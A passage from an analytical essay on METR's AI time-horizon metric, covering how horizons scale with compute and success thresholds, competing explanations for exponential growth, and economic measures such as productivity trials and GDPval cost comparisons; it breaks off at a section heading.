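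GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour. Leading models thus crossed most of the easy stretch in under a year, so some of the rapid growth in that period may come from the tasks. This possibility also matters for the dispute over the 2024 acceleration. The effect of the tasks can't explain fast growth since then, because every leading model since has had a horizon above 30 minutes.

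### What a tenfold increase in compute buys

All these doubling times are measured against calendar time. The main attempt to relate the horizon to compute is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). It compared models of different sizes within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because training methods hardly vary within each family. The horizon rose with training compute roughly as a power law, with an elasticity of 0.454.

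A tenfold increase in training compute therefore multiplies the horizon by $10^{0.454}$, or about 2.8, if the algorithms stay the same. Doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute, and increasing it tenfold takes about 160 times as much. The next table starts from a model with a one-hour horizon.

| Training compute (first model = 1) | 50% horizon | Hours added | Hours added per extra unit of compute |
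|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 hour | – | – |
| 10 | 2.84 hours | 1.84 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 8.09 hours | 5.25 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 23.0 hours | 14.9 | 0.02 |

Each doubling of compute adds more hours to the time horizon than the previous doubling did, but each additional unit of compute adds fewer hours than the last. If gains are measured in doublings of the horizon instead of hours, each doubling of compute adds the same amount.

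The evidence for the 0.454 estimate is thin. Whitfill and colleagues had to infer the Qwen models' horizons from their scores on other benchmarks. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. The resulting dataset had 30 points. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark.

The line also levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same amount of text, which left the biggest with too little for its size. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss under Hoffmann's law. The fit improved to 95%, but a curve with a gradually falling elasticity still fitted slightly better, at 97%. They call the evidence broadly consistent with a power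 law but not decisive.

The estimated return to compute is larger when measured over time, because algorithms improve as well. OpenAI's total research compute, including experiments, grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon of its models from 2018 to 2025, so a tenfold increase in compute went with roughly a tenfold increase in horizon. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, so the whole tenfold gain is ultimately due to compute. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates on its own while hardware stays fixed. Including researchers' labour makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

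In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute grows more slowly from about 2028. With those projections, the model puts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, a one-month horizon comes seven years later than the simple trend suggests. A falling elasticity lengthens the delays, increasing the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

The forecast for a one-week (40-hour) horizon has already proved wrong, as far as the different task suites can be compared. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours by November 2026. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, even a steady doubling every seven months, with no slowdown, would have reached 40 hours only around the start of 2028.

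A fixed elasticity of 0.454 is hard to reconcile with a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. When the horizon doubled every seven months, it grew about 3.4-fold a year, which required effective compute to grow about 15-fold. Training compute accounted for roughly a factor of four, and Whitfill and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3.5 to algorithms (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 37). At a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold a year, which would require effective compute to grow about 160-fold. If training compute still grows fourfold, algorithms would have to improve 40-fold a year.

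An elasticity estimated from open models of 2024 seems unlikely to carry over to models that are trained with extensive reinforcement learning and write out long reasoning. Nobody has published an equivalent estimate for those models.

### Stricter success thresholds

Few people would delegate work to a model that fails half the time. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports that GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon is 25 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that, for models in general, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days.

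Rearranging METR's formula gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$h_p = h_{50}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

GPT-5's two horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.81. The last three rows below extrapolate from that value.

| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

If $\beta$ does not change as models improve, all these horizons grow by the same factor, and ten times the training compute multiplies each by 2.8. But making a model dependable on a given task takes a lot of compute. At an elasticity of 0.454, raising GPT-5's success on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes from 50% to 80% would take about 40 times the training compute, and raising it to 99% would take about 250,000 times.

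Nobody has checked the entries at the bottom of the table. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, but measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. It would also need almost flawless scoring, because broken tasks limit the measured success rate.

### Other kinds of work and other budgets

When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

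The measured growth rate of the horizon can also differ between benchmarks, sometimes because of how human completion times are estimated. On SWE-bench Verified the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models of the same period. Kwa and colleagues suspect the annotators' time estimates, which were too low for the easiest problems. If a weak model's true horizon is 10 minutes and a strong model's is 80, the difference is three doublings. If annotators estimate five minutes for the 10-minute tasks but are right about the 80-minute ones, the difference becomes four doublings, and progress seems a third faster.

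The horizon also depends on inference compute. Kwa and colleagues let agents use enough tokens for their success rates to level off, which is harder with newer models because they may keep improving as they use more. The UK's AI Security Institute limits agents to 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests. METR quotes the institute as explaining that success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes the calculation possible, but the resulting horizon describes the model at that token budget.

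METR has discussed replacements for the pass mark. A continuous time horizon would measure how long a person needs to match the agent's actual score on a task, which uses more of the information in each attempt. The expenditure horizon compares people and agents on equal budgets.

### Clean tasks

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and can be graded by a program. To examine this difference, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved about as fast on the messier half as on the cleaner half. If the same holds for most jobs, the measured horizon would be too high for them, but its growth rate would be roughly right.

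METR concedes that even its messier tasks are tidier than real work, and that agents perform substantially worse when someone judges the result as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The November evaluations include tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as welcoming the change and saying that much more work is needed.

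*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes both the level and the slope of METR's time-horizon trend, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At 80% success, Naam estimates that METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, OpenAI's internal horizon would follow the same trend about five doublings later, or a year and a half at the recent pace. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend predicts, so the ratio is growing.

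His METR figures are horizons that others extrapolated from models' scores on Epoch AI's index, not measurements, and a few months is a short time to judge a trend. Still, if the internal figures hold up, the 2025 result on messiness no longer applies, and the returns to compute are lower on real research work than on METR's tasks, even when both are counted in doublings.

### Few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that only 14 of the original tasks fell in that range. A company that trained its models on similar problems could shift the curve considerably. Tasks outside the range also affect the fit, but the estimates still depend heavily on those 14.

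The obvious remedy is to add more long tasks, but money is not the only obstacle, according to a METR researcher's comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. MirrorCode, a set of long tasks built by METR and Epoch AI, turned out to be less representative than the existing suite, and models seem to have partly saturated it while it was still in development.

The human completion times are another weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis without treating them as exact in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and failed. Accounting for these failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in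 every version of the analysis.

The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. Those people would have finished the tasks faster than the people who did the easy ones could have, which would make the newest models' horizons too short compared with those of older models. The true growth would then be faster than METR's chart shows. Testing for this bias would require data that METR has not released.

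## Why the time horizon grows exponentially

One explanation for the steady doubling is that long tasks are chains of steps, so small gains in reliability at each step compound into large gains in the length of task a model can complete. Another is that METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, and that time may rise exponentially with the task's difficulty.

### Compounding errors

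Take the earlier model of a long task, in which an agent fails each step independently with probability $\varepsilon$ and a single failure ruins the task. Setting its chance of completing $n$ steps, $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, equal to a required success rate $q$ gives the horizon:

$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the 50% horizon, from 69 steps to 138. At 50% accuracy per step, the same gain of half a percentage point would lengthen the horizon from 1 step to 1.01.

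*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks make progress look slower than it is. For the 50% horizon to grow from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, accuracy per step must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy, from 21 percentage points for the first to 2 for the last.

The horizon grows exponentially over time only if the error rate halves at regular intervals, which compounding alone does not ensure. If the error rate instead started at 1% and fell by 0.1 percentage points a year, the horizon would take five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and it would become infinite after ten years. Fogelson and colleagues derive the regular halving from scaling laws. Error falls as a power of compute, and compute has grown exponentially, so error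 falls exponentially with time.

The model correctly predicts exponential growth, but the growth is too slow if errors fall only as fast as the loss on general text. Under this model, the horizon's elasticity with respect to compute equals the exponent at which errors fall as compute grows. Hoffmann's exponent is about 0.154, whereas Whitfill and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.454. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, an exponent of 0.154 gives a doubling time of about 20 months, not seven. Either errors on METR's tasks fall much faster than the loss on general text, or something besides compounding lengthens the horizon.

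### Following a plan without mistakes

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail long tasks because they cannot work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They had therefore supplied all the necessary knowledge and a complete plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

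Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first addition. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Falling that low by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of about 95.5%. Larger models lasted longer, although their accuracy on the first addition barely differed.

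Accuracy per turn also fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, so the length of the text caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but they still did worse when some were wrong.

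Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do many more additions in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six without reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built on V3, managed over 100.

At an 80% success rate, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one answer, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these lengths would imply per-step accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. GPT-5's horizon is 18 times Gemini's, but their scores on a test of single additions would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. The task is artificial, though, because numbers can be added in any order. Sinha and colleagues concede that real tasks offer many possible actions and often more than one correct plan.

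### A half-life for agents

METR's tasks are not divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses human time instead and proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Under this model, the agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person one day has a 25% chance of completing one that takes two days.

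The horizon at success rate $p$ is $\ln p/\ln 0.5$ times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. If the failure rate halves every seven months, all these horizons double in the same time, which fits METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at nearly the same pace. The 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

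Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. It fitted some agents better and others worse. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

### Where a constant failure rate does not fit

The gap was much larger for a later model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Noise could account for much of this difference. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* gives a confidence interval for the 50% horizon that starts at 1 hour 49 minutes, which would predict an 80%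 horizon of 35 minutes. The same discussion notes that the model solved about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but half of the tasks between four and 16 hours.

Agents also fail very short tasks more often than a constant half-life predicts. With a half-life of 12 hours, an agent should complete 99.9% of one-minute tasks. METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and that these failures also distort its own fitted curve. When its analyst counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the curve became steeper and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

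Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as the task goes on:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa = 1$ and falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is smaller. Hamilton's estimates of $\kappa$ were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

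The next table shows how much the choice of curve matters for an agent with GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's curve uses the slope implied by GPT-5's published horizons.

| | Constant failure rate | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | 7 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Success on an 18-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 16% |

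Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve fitted better for seven others. The two curves agree in the middle, where most of the data are. At 99% success, Ord puts the difference between them at a factor of 20 and calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

A falling failure rate would make sense if agents repaired their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine errors in ten. Only 0.1% of steps then ruin the task, and the 50% horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. Fixing 95% of errors would double the horizon with the same accuracy per step. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where trying something that fails is part of the work. Sinha and colleagues counted any error as the end of the run, so their horizons don't include error correction. Ord suggested that people's success declines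 slowly with task length because they are better at correcting earlier failures. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would lower their success rate to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

### What an average over tasks can hide

Hamilton's curves do not show that an agent's failure rate falls during any single task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task without failing and a 10% chance for a hard one, and that half the tasks are of each kind. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 36.5% of three-hour tasks. The overall failure rate seems to fall steeply, although the rate within each task is constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a Weibull curve with $\kappa$ below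 1 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task.

Repeated runs can help tell these apart. In the example, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%. This equals the success rate on two-hour tasks. The two are always equal if the failure rate within each task is constant and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths. If the failure rate rises during a task, one two-hour run is less likely to succeed than two one-hour runs are to both succeed.

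Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling rate. In the older data, the results pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. In the newer data, they pointed to a rising rate for three of the five strong models for which Zhao could compare runs from different batches. When Zhao limited the newer data to tasks with measured human times, the results did not point to a rising rate for any of the ten strong models.

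The test assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked this with chains of simple calculations. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. For gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew to 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. Steps in a longer task can therefore be harder from the start, and a rising failure rate in METR's data might come from this rather than from errors building up.

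The distinction changes how much a gain in reliability lengthens the horizon. Halving the failure rate throughout every task doubles the horizon if the rate is constant within each task, whatever the mix of tasks. If the rate actually falls within each task along a Weibull curve with $\kappa = 0.6$, the same improvement lengthens the horizon 3.2-fold. If the rate rises in proportion to the time already spent ($\kappa = 2$), the horizon grows only 1.4-fold. Halving the failure rate at regular intervals produces exponential growth in all three cases, but at a different pace in each.

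### The human clock

The exponential growth may instead come from how the time people need rises with difficulty. Suppose each step up in difficulty doubles the time a programmer needs, so that eleven successive tasks take 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. If new models master one more step every seven months, the difficulty they can handle rises at a constant rate, but their time horizon doubles every seven months.

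People's completion times do vary by multiples, not by fixed numbers of minutes. METR compared the times of people who had finished the same task and found that they roughly followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. About 80% of attempts were within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. Psychologists find similar distributions in data ranging from reaction times to times on untimed tests. They often model the logarithm of the time as the question's difficulty minus the person's ability, plus some random variation, so a fixed increase in difficulty multiplies the time by a fixed factor. The contractors who took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers fit this pattern, but this doesn't mean that the maintainers were 5 to 18 times as able.

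This evidence is weaker for differences between tasks than for differences between people. A lognormal spread of times on one task shows that skill and luck multiply the time, but not that an eight-hour task is three equal steps harder than a one-hour task. Testing that would require a measure of difficulty that does not depend on time, and Hamilton points out that difficulty and time are practically the same thing in METR's data. Fithian's finding that difficulty for AI rises roughly with the logarithm of human time does not settle the question either, because compounding errors would produce much the same pattern.

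A model's plain score on METR's suite, the share of tasks it completes, rises by about six percentage points each time its horizon doubles. This is mostly because of how METR chose its tasks. The 228 tasks range in length from about one second to 30 hours, a span of nearly 17 doublings, and they are spread fairly evenly over it, so each doubling contains about 6% of them. When a model's horizon doubles, its success curve shifts one doubling toward longer tasks, and its score rises by about that much. If the score rises at a constant rate, the horizon therefore grows exponentially.

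This link depends on which tasks METR chose. If their lengths had been spread evenly up to 30 hours, a six-point gain in the score would correspond to about 1.8 extra hours of time horizon, at least away from the ends of the range. The score is therefore not independent evidence that the logarithm is the right unit.

### One step between two models

After METR's March 2026 correction, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, the newer model added 426, more than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, it added 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2's two-second horizon and Opus 4.5. That gain corresponds to about eight points of raw score, or five months of progress at one doubling every four months, which is a good result for three months.

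The size of the step is uncertain. Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes on METR's private tasks alone, mostly because it did extremely well on a few public machine-learning problems, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on. Removing the public tasks changes most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%, so on private tasks the step was probably closer to half a doubling, and smaller than all the earlier gains combined. But the oddity does not depend on these two models. Whenever the horizon doubles, the gain in minutes equals all the earlier gains combined, so anyone who measures ability in minutes has to accept a leap of that size at every doubling.

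The logarithm of the horizon is the simpler unit under either explanation. It rises by a fixed amount with each halving of the error rate if errors compound, or with each level of difficulty if the exponential comes from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. A longer or cleaner trend in METR's chart could not show which explanation is right.

### Data that would separate the explanations

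The explanations disagree about whether an eight-hour task is harder than a one-hour task because it offers more chances to slip or because it contains something harder. Existing data count against slips as the main cause. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on every run of every task near its horizon, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of those tasks. In METR's tests, this happened on about two thirds of them. Zhao cites a similar result for METR's data as a whole, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

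Compounding can still explain this if the failures come from missing skills instead of slips. Suppose an agent lacks 2% of the skills that software work requires. A task that needs 34 different skills has an even chance of needing at least one that the agent lacks, in which case the agent fails it on every run. Longer tasks need more skills, so the agent fails more of them, and halving the share of missing skills doubles the horizon.

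Researchers could separate the effect of the number of steps from that of difficulty by comparing tasks that take people equally long. For example, they could compare a chain of sixty ten-minute jobs, each using the result of the last, with a ten-hour problem that nobody can divide up. An agent with a constant failure rate per human minute should succeed equally often on both, while an agent limited by difficulty should do much better on the chain. METR's current suite does not allow this comparison, because METR tries to avoid tasks that split easily into independent parts and has not sorted the rest by number of steps.

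Recording where each run goes wrong would also help distinguish random slips, which would be scattered along the task, from a missing skill, which would stop every run at the same place. Zhao recommends checking at preset points whether a run is still correct, and giving agents the same opening steps in tasks of different lengths.

To test whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder, METR would need to measure difficulty separately from time, for instance by the share of skilled people who can finish a task with no time limit. If that share stays high for long tasks, they mainly take more time, but if it falls steadily with each doubling of completion time, they are also harder.

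## Economic value as the measure

A time horizon measures how long people would need for a task, whether or not anyone would pay for the result, while economic measures put a price on the result. A prominent argument for spending ever more on compute depends on this economic value rising much faster than intelligence does.

### Altman's claim

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. He adds that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature", and therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

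Let intelligence be $I = \log_{10} C$, where $C$ is resources. If value grows exponentially with intelligence, as $10^{kI}$, it equals $C^k$, a power law. As $C$ grows, value per unit of resources then falls if $k$ is below one and rises if $k$ is above one. If value grows super-exponentially with intelligence, the exponent on $C$ rises as $C$ grows. The table compares two invented functions, $10^{I/2}$ and $10^{I^2/4}$.

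| Resources | Intelligence | Exponential value | Value per unit of resources | Super-exponential value | Value per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 32 | 0.03 | 178 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 316 | 0.003 | 1.8 million | 18 |

Over the first three rows, value per dollar falls to a tenth of its starting level on both curves. After that, further investment looks not worthwhile on one curve and very attractive on the other.

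Testing the claim about intelligence requires a measure of intelligence that isn't derived from the resources, and models that differ in compute but share their training methods. Epoch AI's index roughly fits the claim, but the time horizon does not, because it follows a power law in compute. Whether the claim holds therefore depends partly on the unit used to measure intelligence.

Testing the claim about value requires data on the dollar value of what people do with models at several levels of intelligence, at the same date and the same prices. Altman gives no such figures. But his two claims together imply that value eventually rises faster than any fixed power of compute, whatever the unit of intelligence.

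### What counts as value

Suppose a consultant paid $60 an hour needs ten hours to write a report, and AI cuts this to seven, saving $180 in wages. The consultant's firm would pay up to $180 for the AI's help, or more if finishing early wins it a contract. If several developers offer equally good models, competition might push the price down to $5, which is all the revenue the developer gets. The economy's output rises only by what the consultant produces in the three spare hours.

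A better model that cut the work to five hours would raise the wage saving from $180 to $300. But the developer's revenue might stay at $5 if its rivals had caught up, and output might not change if the client still took a month to approve the report.

Work that only people can do also flattens the curve. If meetings take two of the ten hours, the whole job can never be done more than five times as fast. Doing the other eight hours of work four times as fast makes the whole job 2.5 times as fast, and doing that work eight times as fast makes the job only 3.3 times as fast.

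Competition between users can have the opposite effect. If two trading firms compete for the same $1 million profit and the firm with the better forecast gets all of it, a slightly better model is worth up to $1 million to either firm. That value disappears when the other firm buys the same model, and the economy gains little because most of the profit comes from other traders.

The consultancy SemiAnalysis expects such differences between industries to dominate. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) predicts that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mainly from sectors that can earn high returns on the best models. The benchmark therefore covers fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and AI research, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks already cannot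 justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. If that is right, willingness to pay has levelled off for those tasks but is still rising steeply for others, and the curve for the whole economy depends on the share of each kind of task.

### Professionals with weaker and stronger models

The most direct experiments give workers models trained with different amounts of compute. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an experiment in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 short tasks from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translator worked with one of 13 models, assigned at random, or with no AI. Experienced translators graded the results, and participants earned bonuses for good grades.

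Each tenfold increase in training compute cut translators' time per task by 12.3% and raised their grades by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Their earnings per minute, including bonuses, rose by 16.1%. Translators who had been slow on a first task without AI gained the most. Their time fell by 21.1% per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for those who had been fast.

In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and ranged from revising a financial report to making slides. Using a model released a year later cut task time by about 8%. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a reduction of about 6%, but this estimate is so imprecise (p ≈ 0.31) that the data are compatible with no effect.

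Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms. That split depends on the compute estimate, which is imprecise and may include some of the benefit of better algorithms.

These returns are small. At 12.3% per tenfold increase, doubling a translator's speed would take about 190,000 times the training compute. That looks far from super-exponential value, but the trials measure only how much faster people do work they could already do. They would miss the value of a model that made an entirely new kind of project possible.

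When the time a task takes falls by a steady 8% a year, the yearly gains shrink if measured in minutes saved but grow if measured in tasks completed. A 25-minute task gets 2 minutes shorter in the first year, 1.8 in the second and 1.7 in the third, while the number of these tasks a worker can finish in eight hours rises from 19.2 to 20.9, 22.7 and 24.7.

On analytical tasks, the quality of the models' unaided answers rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged over 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had. They improved the drafts of weak models but made those of the strongest models worse, even though a grade of 5 or more would have doubled their pay. A firm would therefore see a large return to compute if it used the models' answers directly, but none if it measured the quality of the work of people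 using AI.

The participants used chatbots with little access to tools, so the trial probably understates what current agents add. On tasks that required several steps in other software, the yearly gain was 4.8%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Merali extrapolates to a 20% rise in US productivity over ten years by multiplying the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), labour's share of costs (57%) and a 175% gain in output per hour. But the formula requires the percentage saving in labour cost per task, not the percentage gain in output. If a worker gets 2.75 times as much done, labour cost per task falls by 64%, which would lower the forecast to about 7%.

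A capable model may not save software developers any time. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

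In a follow-up that METR reported in early 2026, developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers avoided submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the true saving was larger. Neither study varied the compute behind the models, so the change from the first study to the second combines the effects of newer models, better tools and more practice.

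### Finished work and the cost of checking it

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professionals on finished pieces of work. OpenAI built the benchmark from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US output. The tasks, such as producing a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a slide deck, take an expert about seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared each model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better. The scores of OpenAI's successive models rose roughly linearly over time.

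GDPval's main score counts all tasks equally instead of weighting them by dollar value, so a $13 task counts as much as a $4,114 one. A task's value is the expert's hours multiplied by the typical wage. Models won less often on longer tasks, so weighting the results by value would probably lower their scores.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated savings separately. An expert's work cost $361 per task on average, while GPT-5's cost about 76 cents, making the model 474 times cheaper. But someone has to check the model's work, which took 109 minutes and cost $86. If the expert then redoes every task where the model's version is worse, the expected cost is

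$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the cost of running the model, $R$ the cost of review, $w$ the model's win rate and $H$ the cost of the expert's own work. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, which gives $0.76 + 86 + 0.61 \times 361$, or $307. Its advantage falls from 474-fold to 1.18-fold. The last three rows below assume higher win rates at the same running cost.

| Win rate | Expected cost | Saving per task | Expert's cost divided by expected cost |
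|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | $402 | −$41 | 0.90 |
| 39% (GPT-5) | $307 | $54 | 1.18 |
| 60% | $231 | $130 | 1.56 |
| 80% | $159 | $202 | 2.27 |
| 100% | $87 | $274 | 4.16 |

Using the model loses money if its win rate is below about 24%. Above that, the dollar saving rises linearly with the win rate, while the ratio in the last column rises increasingly fast. Neither can exceed its value in the bottom row as long as an expert spends 109 minutes on review. Making GPT-5 free would save less than $1 more per task, whereas halving the review time would save $43 more.

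The calculation undervalues GPT-5's losing work, which graders most often described as acceptable but weaker, and which a client might have used without changes. But it also favors the model by leaving out the damage from the roughly 3% of failures that graders called catastrophic.

Not every recent model has improved on this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, rates them by Elo on an adapted version of GDPval. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. It took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor. On a separate test of business workflows, GPT-6 Astra scored 69% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60%. The models rank in opposite orders on the two tests, so whether the newer model appears more valuable depends on the work being tested.

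### When nearly good enough is worth little

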